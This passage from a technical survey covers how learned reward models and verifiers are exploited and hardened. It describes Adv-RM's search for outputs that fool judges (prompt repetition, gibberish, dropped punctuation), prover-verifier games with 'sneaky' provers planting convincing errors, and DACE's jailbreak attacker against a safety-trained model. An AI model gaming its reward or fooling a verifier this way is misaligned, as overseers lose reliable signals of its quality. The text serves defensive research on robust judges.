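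Rewarding disagreement alone would also turn up answers that both judges score highly, where they differ only about how highly. The attacking policy therefore receives this reward:

- R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)
- R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the model's answers to the prompt x before any reinforcement learning. C is a constant large enough that an answer scoring below T(x) always earns less than one scoring above it. The researchers tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the attacker gains far more by lowering R₂ than by raising R₁ further.

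Suppose λ is 10. A passage of gibberish that scores 0.8 with R₁ and −1.5 with R₂ gets a reward of 0.8 + 15 = 15.8. A flattering answer that scores 2 with both judges gets 2 − 20 = −18. Training therefore steers the attacker away from exploits that both judges score highly.

A filter then keeps only the answers that pass the threshold and have an R₁ − λR₂ value more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.

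Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attack on judges of 8 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeds if R₁ scores the answer above average while the gold judge scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on none. Overtraining a policy against the judge succeeded on only 1.3%, because its answers often stayed good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. On the training prompts, Adv-RM's strict success rate was 93%. It fell to 73% without the filter, 16% without the unequal weights and zero without the threshold.

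The researchers also attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of judges. In these tests, people and two large language models decided whether each exploit really was worse than the answer it had outscored.

| Judge under attack | Exploit found | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
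| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

No rival attack scored above 24% with the human raters, who compared 50 samples per method. The exploits hardly transferred from one judge to another, unlike the evasive answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment. This is partly because the search looks for answers that some other judge scores low.

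### Building the new judge

Each exploit becomes the rejected answer in a new pair. The preferred answer is an ordinary answer to the same prompt. To qualify, it must get a score from R₁, the current judge, that is above the average for ordinary answers. R₁ scores the exploit even higher, so it ranks every added pair the wrong way round.

The first round adds about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data. In the second round, the researchers attack the retrained judge and add the exploits they find to the enlarged set, so the round-2 data still includes the round-1 exploits. They train a new judge from scratch in both rounds.

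Retraining from scratch removes the risk of overwriting what the previous judge learned, because the new judge inherits none of its weights. Keeping the old pairs ensures that the new judge still trains on the earlier exploits. If an update during training makes an old exploit score higher, it also raises the loss on those pairs, and later batches push the weights back.

A judge retrained from scratch may still learn to handle some old exploits less well than others. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so the judge can do badly on a small exploit family if that helps with the rest. It may also develop weak spots that the previous judge never had.

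Retraining the judge from scratch takes much less compute than searching for exploits. Bukharin and colleagues report that training an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 32 GPU-hours, while training a policy, either the attacker or the final one, takes 192. Two rounds of Adv-RM therefore add 2 × (192 + 32) = 448 GPU-hours to the 224 of ordinary RLHF, for a total of 672. Judge training accounts for 64 of the added hours. The total appears to leave out the second judge, which would add another 32 GPU-hours if the developers had to train one.

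Repeated restarts are harder to justify on a large dataset. With 30,000 original comparisons and 1,000 new exploit pairs a round, ten restarts of one epoch each would process 355,000 comparisons in total, while ten updates on only the newest pairs would process 10,000. *HARVE* (2026) describes fine-tuning on adversarial pairs as costly and hard to repeat for each new exploit, and proposes editing the judge's final scoring layer without any training. Across eight judges, the edit raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of exploit by 21.1 points and beat the stronger of its fine-tuning baselines by 13.7 points.

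In the experiments with a gold judge, policies did best when their judge had trained on around 1,000 exploit pairs, and did worse when it had trained on more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the judge overfitted because the pairs were too alike. A growing store of exploits could lead to the same overfitting, although pairs from different rounds should vary more than pairs from a single attack.

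### Better policy training, but no test of retention

Bukharin and colleagues used the retrained judges to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared Adv-RM with ordinary RLHF, two ensembles (the mean score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement) and RRM, a method that adds comparisons with answers to unrelated prompts. With real preference data, policies trained against Adv-RM judges kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. RRM performed best of the other methods, though its training was less stable. With a gold judge, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best score a policy reached. Most of its benefit came later in training, when the true quality of the other policies was falling.

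On RewardBench, the Adv-RM judge scored 83.99% and the ordinary judge 83.29%. The Adv-RM judge was 2.9 points more accurate on difficult chat comparisons and 1.1 points less accurate on ordinary ones. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of a judge to keep, so it is not an independent test. Still, the scores show no sign that the exploit pairs damaged the judge's general ability.

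Attack success, as judged by DeepSeek-R1, declined over the rounds. The researchers stopped after the second round, when the attack no longer worked. Policy performance had also levelled off by then, so a third round would have brought little.

That plot shows the results of fresh attacks on each new judge. Bukharin and colleagues report no test of the final judge on the exploits from round 1, so they assume that it still resists them. The assumption is reasonable, because the old pairs were in the training data, and a new attack could have rediscovered an old exploit if the judge had become vulnerable to it again. But the attacker needs only one weakness per prompt, so it gains nothing by trying an old exploit while a new one is working, and when it fails, it may not have tried the old one.

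### When the attack stops working

A failed search shows only that this attacker, starting from this model and with this much training, did not find a weakness. The most obvious gap is that the search avoids answers both judges overrate, as in the flattery example above. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such exploits. The gap matters more for values than for punctuation, since two judges trained on the same annotators' preferences are likely to share those annotators' biases.

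Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how far protection against one attack carries over to others. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against particular attacks, then edited rejected answers step by step to try to make them outscore the preferred ones. HotFlip, an attack that uses the judge's gradients to choose which words or word fragments to swap, succeeded 95.3% of the time against an ordinary judge and 68.3% against a judge trained to resist it. When a language model proposed plausible replacement words instead, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time against the ordinary judge and 97.0% against the HotFlip-trained one. Some protection carried over, since the attack needed an average of 76 edits against the HotFlip-trained judge instead of 49.

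A developer who watched only HotFlip's success rate would have overestimated the judge. Search size also matters, and Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits because lower limits made the judges look misleadingly robust. They also point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's judges against standard attacks like these. However, word-swapping is quite different from what a policy does in training, and a judge could fail such tests and still be a usable training signal.

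*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a judge much closer to a judge of values. The judge scores replies in counselling conversations and learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. While a policy trained against it, a language model read samples of the policy's replies and listed habits that the judge seemed to reward. One was opening with "Okay", which rose from almost none of the replies to about 60% when it was not penalised. Another was asking several questions at once.

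The researchers then built about 15,000 pairs from the policy's own replies. In each pair, the preferred reply scored in the judge's top quarter and showed none of the listed habits, while the rejected reply to the same prompt showed at least one. They trained a new judge on these pairs and roughly 30,000 original comparisons. Its accuracy on the usual test set was almost unchanged, at 78.61% compared with 78.48% before.

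A new policy exploited this judge too. The policy's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental-health conversations, rose and then fell while the judge's scores kept climbing. The habits that emerged were mostly different from those in the first run, which suggests that the new judge had stopped rewarding many of the old ones. If so, this is better evidence of retention than anything in the Adv-RM experiments. But it covers only one retraining, and the language model that lists the habits might not name the same ones if run again. The result shows more clearly that exploits remained even after adding 15 times as many pairs as Adv-RM adds in its first round.

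Baldo and colleagues prefer to leave the judge unchanged and subtract a penalty for each listed habit while the policy trains. With the original judge, the penalties kept the MindEval score at 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 without them. Their system drops a penalty once no sampled reply triggers it. This is also a form of forgetting, because an old habit could then return until the language model detects it again.

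### Good answers that look like exploits

No person checks the labels that Adv-RM adds. It labels an answer bad when one judge scores it far below another, but a good answer of an unfamiliar kind can also get such a score. For example, a reply that questions the premise of a moral dilemma might get a low score from R₂ only because few replies in R₂'s training data did so.

Bukharin and colleagues reply that answers far from the training data are likely to be poor. They found that disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold judge's score among ordinary answers, which makes it useless as a sign of quality there. Among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. These results support the strict filter and are also the reason they give for not penalising disagreement throughout policy training.

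The human ratings give a rough error rate for the added labels. For the two Nemotron judges, raters did not confirm that the exploit was worse in 17% and 21% of cases, though they may have considered some of these ties. At that rate, 1,000 added pairs would include about 170 to 210 labels that people would not support. Llama 405B confirmed that the exploit was worse in only 24% of cases for one of these judges, but the researchers counted a model's verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, and they suspect that the exploits fooled the model judges as well. Human raters confirmed 83% of cases for the same judge, which fits that explanation.

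All this evidence comes from exploits that are easy to recognise, such as gibberish and missing punctuation, so we can infer little from it about moral or political answers, on which people disagree. The pair rule also adds a bias, because the preferred answer is always an ordinary one that R₁ already scored well. A judge could lower its loss on these pairs by learning to give unusual answers low scores. That would make it harder to exploit but also less likely to reward a good new idea. Since the pairs stay in the data, every later judge would learn the same bias.

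*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) reduces this bias by searching for the judge's mistakes in both directions. A policy trained on the normal preferences generates good answers, and at each word the search picks continuations the judge scores low. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, generates bad answers, and the search picks continuations the judge scores high. The new pairs therefore include good answers the judge had underrated. The paper uses Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether sampled answers were still good or bad as intended.

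Pathmanathan and Huang also retrained from scratch on the original data plus the failures, which enlarged the training sets by about 10%. On average, the new judges held up better when answers were altered with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters, although they did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, which are small differences for tests of 512 examples. They do not claim to find every failure, and they suggest having people label the discovered answers before a judge trains on them.

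## Verifiers trained on errors from earlier rounds

In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key for the labelling that Pathmanathan and Huang would leave to people. The key lets them confirm that a deliberately wrong solution is wrong, so they can fill a judge's training data with planted errors and rarely mislabel one. Several groups have set up a game between a model that plants errors and a judge that learns to catch them, and they keep errors from earlier rounds for later training.

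Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. They wanted a strong model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check, a property they call legibility. They were not trying to prevent forgetting. Training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to check. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they assessed solutions from such a model.

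The problems are grade-school word problems with one right answer, so checking solutions to them is very different from judging values. But the verifier still faces an opponent that finds new exploits each round, and the researchers had to decide how much material from earlier rounds to keep.

### The rules of the game

Kirchner and colleagues call the strong model the prover and the weak one the verifier. This report calls them the policy and the judge. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. The helpful prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, while the sneaky prover should write an incorrect solution that convinces it.

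Let h(x) and s(x) be the helpful and sneaky solutions to a problem x. The verifier gives a solution z a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1, its estimate that z is correct. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. The researchers want two properties:

- Completeness: for every x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every prover s′ in the same model family, if c(x, s′(x)) = 0, then v(x, s′(x)) = 0.

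Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. A perfectly sound verifier would have full coverage, because soundness rules out every exploit such a prover could write, old or new.

The verifier's objective is to classify both kinds of solution correctly:

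R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

Here l is a loss that reaches its minimum, 0, only when the verifier's score equals the true correctness. The prover's objective is

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

The second input to r is 1 when the solution fits the prover's role, meaning it is correct for the helpful prover or incorrect for the sneaky one. Any solution that fits the role must receive a higher reward than any that does not. Among solutions that fit, those with higher verifier scores must receive higher rewards.

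The verifier moves first, choosing how it will score every solution, knowing that the prover will then pick its best response. If neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the outcome is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are at such an equilibrium. Soundness holds at equilibrium because, if the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover would earn more by switching to that solution.

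The same argument rules out forgetting. If the verifier stopped rejecting an exploit from round 1, the sneaky prover would gain by going back to it, which is the cycling described earlier.

Real training has no such guarantee. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any possible solution, and nobody knows how to find the equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. Kirchner and colleagues alternate between training the verifier and training the prover, so the verifier learns only from errors that earlier provers made.

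### A balanced mixture of past provers

Each round begins by training the verifier. The researchers collect solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all previous rounds, giving each previous round an equal share and balancing each prover's contribution so that half its solutions are correct. The verifier learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones using the Bradley–Terry loss plus a small penalty on the square of its scores. The penalty keeps the scores centred near zero, which avoids the arbitrary offsets that complicated the ensembles in iterated RLHF.

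The number of solutions per problem stays the same in every round, so new errors displace older solutions. This resembles Wolf and colleagues' constant-size sample. Suppose the verifier trains on 20 solutions to each problem and all the provers contribute equally. After one round of attacks, the initial prover and the round-1 prover supply 10 solutions each. After four rounds, five provers supply 4 each. Training the verifier never takes more compute, but it includes fewer examples of each old exploit as the rounds go on.

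Only the data mixture changes between rounds. The verifier and the prover both return to their initial weights, so, as in Adv-RM, anything the verifier retains must come from the stored examples. The restart takes little compute, since the verifier in the main experiments had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover's role is random, so half of its training goes into writing wrong solutions, which takes more compute than the restart.

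Kirchner and colleagues published no comparison of different mixtures, such as one with the older provers and one without. They tuned the shares for one verifier size, choosing them according to whether robustness increased across rounds, and reused them for other sizes. The tuning suggests that the mixture mattered, but it also means that the rise in robustness at that size is partly a result of how they chose the settings.

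### Why the errors had to be convincing

The researchers tried two versions of the prover's reward that use its role. Let V be the verifier's raw score and V′ the same score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The version that worked best, signed relative convincingness, is:

- V′, if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role
- −V′, if V′ > 0 and the solution does not fit the role
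- −1, if V′ ≤ 0

The alternative, correctness-gated convincingness, gives V when the solution fits the role and −2 when it does not.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1, −1.5 and −1.5, which average 0. Under the first reward, a wrong solution with a score of 2 earns 2, and each unconvincing solution earns −1 whether it is right or wrong. Under the second, an unconvincing solution earns −1.5 if it is wrong and −2 if it is correct, so the prover can improve its reward by making obvious mistakes.

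With the second reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, but its solutions became convincing more slowly. The number of training steps it needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier was relying on style, though the drop could also mean that it had lost some protection. If the helpful and sneaky provers write in different styles, the verifier can separate right from wrong solutions without learning any mathematics.

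They tested this by training a very small classifier to tell which role had produced a solution. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the first reward, the classifier scored close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the second, the two roles remained easy to tell apart. Storing old exploits carries this risk, because a judge can score well on a large store by recognising where each example came from.

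The successful sneaky solutions changed a lot over the rounds. In an early one, about how many glasses of lemonade a charity seller had left, the prover rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. In a later one, about the cost of painting a flat, it set out the calculation properly but divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of about 2.9, which raised the paint needed from three gallons to four. Each solution fooled the verifier in use at the time. A late verifier needs to catch both kinds, and training on subtle arithmetic errors may do little to help it reject rambling solutions.

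### Measuring soundness with fresh attacks

To test soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only in the sneaky role and counted the reinforcement-learning steps each needed to find an exploit. They used three attack rewards: the two above and the verifier's score alone. For the first two, an attack succeeded once 95% of the solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. For the third, which they call goodharting, an attack succeeded once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

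They ran these attacks over five rounds of training with verifiers of different sizes. The attacks generally took longer in later rounds, and larger verifiers resisted them better. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack in the rounds after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they do not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

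None of these measurements tests a late verifier on stored solutions from an early prover. According to OpenAI's summary, an exploit stops convincing the verifier in the next round, once the verifier has trained on it. The verifier could still lose this protection two rounds later. In another of the paper's tests, the verifier picks the best of several solutions, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose over the rounds, but each verifier chose among solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so part of the gain could have come from clearer solutions.

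The attack times offer indirect evidence of retention, much as the restarted policies did in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. If the round-4 verifier no longer resisted an exploit that was easy to find in round 1, the restarted sneaky prover should have succeeded about as quickly as before. It took longer, so the verifier probably still resisted the easiest early exploits. An old weakness that takes more training to find could have reopened without affecting the attack times.

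A further experiment comes closer to ordinary judge training because it has no roles. The prover maximises the verifier's score until its own accuracy falls below 20%. The researchers then add correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. The prover generally needed more steps to overoptimise in later rounds, although a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute became less robust at some point. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with the other two rewards, robustness did not always rise over the rounds, so protection learned from one kind of pressure did not reliably extend to another.

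### The accuracy lost to legibility

OpenAI reports that training against the verifier improved the prover's accuracy half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. But the solutions stayed readable. In the main test with people, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the initial model's.

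Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original accuracy loss at 20 points (60% instead of 80%). They avoid it by splitting the prover in two, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze its weights. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

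This requires a narrower definition of completeness, in which the verifier must accept the translated solution whenever it is correct, but the translator no longer has to be correct on every problem. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of their game are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for the verifier. The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems, and the translated solutions on 56.9%. Their re-run of the original game reached only 22.3%, so it is a poor basis for estimating the tax. They changed the models, the loss and the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They note that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered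 its accuracy.

Kim and Lee did not test legibility with people, and the example they print is not encouraging. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total over two days if it lent 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out the 126 books for the second day and then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and answers 126. The faithful version is shorter than it was at the start, but readers have to do the missing addition themselves to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

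Kim and Lee's verifier also restarts each round and trains on stored outputs from all rounds so far, but it weights round i in proportion to 2^i, so newer rounds count for more. With outputs from rounds 0 to 8, the newest round makes up 256/511 of the mixture, or about half, and round 0 about 0.2%. Equal weights would give each round 11%. The 2^i weighting lets the verifier adapt quickly to new errors, but the earliest ones almost disappear from its training data. Kim and Lee do not compare the two weightings or test the last verifier on the early outputs. They report that the sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in round 2 than in round 1.

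### Self-Play Critic

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a critic to judge single steps in solutions to mathematics problems. The critic reads the problem and a partial solution, writes a short critique of the latest step, and decides whether that step is correct. Its opponent, the sneaky generator, rewrites a correct step to include an error that should be hard to notice. Both start from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

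The critic first learns from about 21,800 critiques that agree with the human labels in PRM800K, a public dataset of graded solution steps. The generator learns from pairs of correct and incorrect steps in the same dataset. The games then need no new human labels.

An answer key alone cannot show whether a single step is wrong, so Chen and colleagues test how the step affects the final answer. A language model repeatedly completes the solution from both the original step and the altered one. The altered step counts as a valid error if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This strict rule keeps the labels fairly accurate, but it excludes errors from which the model sometimes recovers, so the critic trains mostly on mistakes that prevent a correct answer.

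The winner of each game gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1. The generator also loses if its altered step fails the check. When the researchers left these failures out of its training, only 12.1% of its altered steps were valid errors, compared with 21.5% before any self-play.

Games between the initial models, Critic-0 and Sneaky-0, produced about 6,400 training samples for the critic, and training on these turned Critic-0 into Critic-1. In the second round, the improved generator, Sneaky-1, played against Critic-0, which produced another 6,800 samples. To make Critic-2, Chen and colleagues went back to Critic-0 instead of continuing from Critic-1, and trained it on both sets, which together contain errors from two generators.

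The table shows average accuracy across the four parts of ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 steps that people have marked. For PRM800K and DeltaBench, it shows separately how often each critic recognised correct steps and erroneous steps. DeltaBench contains long solutions from reasoning models, which the critic did not train on.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K, correct steps | PRM800K, erroneous steps | DeltaBench, correct steps | DeltaBench, erroneous steps |
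|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-0 | 70.8% | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| Critic-1 | 76.8% | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| Critic-2 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

Most of the gain on ProcessBench came in the first round. The later rise of 0.9 points is small enough to be partly chance, and accuracy on Omni-MATH, one of the four parts, fell by 1.1 points.

The share of erroneous steps that Critic-2 caught was 9.2 points lower than Critic-1's on PRM800K and 11.2 points lower than Critic-0's on DeltaBench. These drops alone don't show that Critic-2 had forgotten how to find errors, because it was also more willing to accept steps. Critic-1 had caught so many errors on PRM800K partly because it rejected more of everything, including about 40% of the correct steps. A test of forgetting that contains only old exploits cannot separate a lost skill from a greater willingness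 to accept answers, so it should also include good answers, as pairwise tests automatically do.

### Matching the generator with an older critic

Chen and colleagues pair the new generator, Sneaky-1, with the old critic, Critic-0. They first tried pairing Sneaky-1 with Critic-1 and mixing the resulting data with that of round 1, but accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. Sneaky-1 had fooled Critic-1 only 13.2% of the time, compared with 32.5% for Critic-0. They believe the uneven game gave the critic little to learn and may have led to overfitting. They compare it to chess players, who improve most against opponents of similar strength.

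Out of 1,000 valid errors, Critic-1 would miss about 132 and Critic-0 about 325. Half of the critic's training samples must be wrong verdicts, so a critic that makes few mistakes plausibly supplies a narrower set of them. Leagues of game-playing agents also take difficulty into account when selecting past opponents.

Another possible explanation is that the failed version trained a model on a different model's mistakes. In the successful version, Critic-0 trained only on critiques it had written, so the negative examples were its own mistakes. Data from Critic-1 would show Critic-1's mistakes instead. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the failed version started from Critic-0 or Critic-1, so the starting point may have changed along with the opponent.

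The failed version lost 4.8 points even though it also contained the round-1 data. Replay therefore protects a judge against forgetting only if the rest of the training is sound.

For each planted error, the researchers had the critic write four critiques and paired right and wrong verdicts on the same step. In the other ablation, which removed this pairing, Critic-1 reached 75.0% instead of 76.8%. The contrast helps the judge learn, as with the padded and concise answers in the invented example.

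Chen and colleagues also used the critic to guide other models, which had to rewrite any step it rejected. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 78.0% to 83.0%. They did not train the solvers against the critic, so the result doesn't show whether a solver would learn to exploit it.

### Old errors, fresh weights or more data

Both designs retain old examples and protect old skills from being overwritten. Kirchner and colleagues keep a shrinking sample of data from every past prover, while Chen and colleagues keep all the data from only two rounds. Neither group tests its final judge on errors from the first round.

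Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) include a test of this kind in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, which uses a related game to train a model to defend its solutions. One critic points out real mistakes in wrong solutions, another invents mistakes in correct ones, and the model decides whether to change its answer. After each of two rounds, the researchers pool the current and previous data and train again from the initial model. The model judges critiques of its own work, so it is only partly comparable to the judges discussed here.

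Wang and colleagues then tested models from different rounds against each other. The second-round model resisted the first-round misleading critic better than the newer one, and its win rate against a weakly trained critic had risen from 24.0% to 56.3%. It had evidently kept its earlier defence. But two rounds leave little time for forgetting, and the comparison included no model trained without the old data.

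| Game | Data from older rounds | Starting weights each round | Late model tested on early opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Equal share per round, fixed total | Initial verifier | Not reported |
| Kim and Lee | Weight halves with each round of age | Initial verifier | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | All samples from both rounds | Critic-0 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Current and previous round | Initial model | Yes, defence improved |

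All four games combine old data with a restart, so their effects can't be separated. Wang and colleagues merged two datasets because, they say, training on one kind of data after another can cause catastrophic forgetting, but they give no figures. The amount of data also complicates the comparison in Chen and colleagues' second round, as it did with concatenation, because Critic-2 trained on about 13,200 samples and Critic-1 on 6,400. Kirchner and colleagues kept the amount of data constant but never removed the old provers.

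A direct test would need four judges with equally large training sets. Two would train on the latest errors and two on errors from all rounds. In each pair, one would continue from the previous judge and the other would restart. Testing all four on stored errors and correct solutions from every round would show how much each choice reduces forgetting. The stored solutions already have labels, so most of the extra compute would go to training the judges, which takes little compared with training the provers.

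These games would need changes before they could train a judge of values. Kirchner and colleagues use the answer key to label the verifier's data, to check whether the sneaky prover has done its job, and to determine when an attack has succeeded. They expect the method to work wherever there is a finite set of final answers, and name human preference data as something to try later. If people disagree about which answer is worse, a sneaky model could earn its reward for an answer that is merely unpopular. Chen and colleagues' check would also be hard to transfer, because a bad step in a moral argument may not lead to a conclusion that a program can mark as wrong.

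## Replay buffers: choosing which old examples to train on again

All four verifier games rebuilt their training data and restarted the model each round. A judge that trains continuously uses only a few dozen examples at each update, so its developers have to decide which old examples to include in the batch. A replay buffer stores old examples and has rules for choosing among them.

With a buffer B that holds at most N examples, one training step works like this:

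1. The policy writes new outputs, and a person, an answer key or another model labels them.
2. The judge trains on n new examples and m examples drawn from B.
3. Some or all of the new examples enter B.
4. If B now holds more than N examples, some of them leave.

Wolf and colleagues' concatenation is the special case in which nothing ever leaves and the judge trains on the whole store.

Uniform replay, the simplest method, gives each old example the same chance of being drawn. Prioritised replay gives example i a weight w_i, such as the judge's current loss on it, and draws it with probability w_i / Σ_j w_j. Suppose a buffer holds 900 padded answers and 100 false citations, and each batch has room for 30 old examples. Uniform replay draws about 27 padded answers and 3 false citations, even if the judge already handles padding well. If the judge's average loss is 0.1 on padded answers and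 0.9 on false citations, weighting by loss draws about 15 of each.

The eviction rule affects coverage as much as the sampling rule does. A buffer that drops its oldest examples first is a sliding window, so it eventually loses every example of an exploit that the policy has abandoned, however the buffer is sampled. Random eviction keeps a random sample of past examples, with fewer left from older periods. Evicting the examples that the judge handles best makes room for harder ones, but the judge can forget how to handle examples it no longer trains on.

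### A learned judge with two buffers

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a judge of this continuous kind in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Their judge, a discriminator, estimates the probability D that a written chain of reasoning belongs with the good examples. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half. Depending on the version, the judge gives this score at every token, at every fifteenth token or only at the end.

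The judge trains on examples from two buffers. The positive buffer holds the expert's reasoning and any policy reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer. The negative buffer holds policy reasoning that reaches a different answer, and expert reasoning in which the researchers planted errors. The questions come from school mathematics, medical exams and a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects. Since the expert's answer works much like an answer key, this setting is closer to the verifier games than to judging values.

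The buffers keep the 50 most recent batches, and the judge trains on a balanced sample of them, with three judge updates for every policy update. Fanconi and colleagues added them to keep the training data from shifting too fast, not specifically to preserve coverage of old examples. Training lasts 400 steps after a warm-up, so if each step adds one batch, the buffers cover an eighth of the run at a time. A mistake that the policy stops making at step 100 would then leave the negative buffer by about step 150. Expert reasoning and planted errors are added again at every step, so only the policy's own past mistakes disappear.

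With the best scoring frequency for each combination of model and dataset, policies trained on this judge's rewards beat those that only imitated the expert in seven of nine cases. Fanconi and colleagues ran ablations on the reward limits, the number of answers per question and how the examples were constructed, but none removed the buffers, so the gains can't be credited to replay. The buffers also didn't prevent a large drop in accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 38.4% on the mathematics test when the judge scored every token, compared with 85.8% when it scored only the end of the answer.

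One ablation shows that what enters a buffer matters. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, sorting the examples by agreement with the expert's answer raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding planted errors raised the correlation further, to 0.54. Without the sorting, a judge can succeed by telling the expert's style from the policy's, the same shortcut that Kirchner and colleagues suspected in their verifier.

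### How DACE decides what to replay

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate buffer, but to retrain a policy rather than a judge. The policy, called the defender, is a safety-trained language model. An attacker model rewrites requests to make the defender answer harmful ones or refuse harmless ones, and the defender trains to do neither. A fixed guard model, Qwen3Guard, acts as the judge and scores the replies. Like a retrained judge, the defender has to keep recognising attacks that its opponent no longer uses.

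The buffer stores up to 4,000 attacks that have worked at least once. Each entry has a count of successes, s, and a count of failures, f, and a new attack starts with s = 1 and f = 0. Whenever DACE replays an attack, the defender writes four replies. If the guard model marks any of them unsafe, s goes up by 1, and otherwise f does. At the start of each round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9, because results against an earlier defender are weaker evidence about the current one.

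The counts define a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. Here the unknown probability p is the chance that the attack succeeds when replayed:

p ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

This is the posterior, the estimate of p given the counts. With no evidence, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the mean is one half. The table follows one attack that worked when first tried and failed twice on replay in the next round.

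| Event | s | f | Mean of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack enters the buffer | 1 | 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| A new round begins | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66 |
| First replay fails | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9/3.9 ≈ 0.49 |
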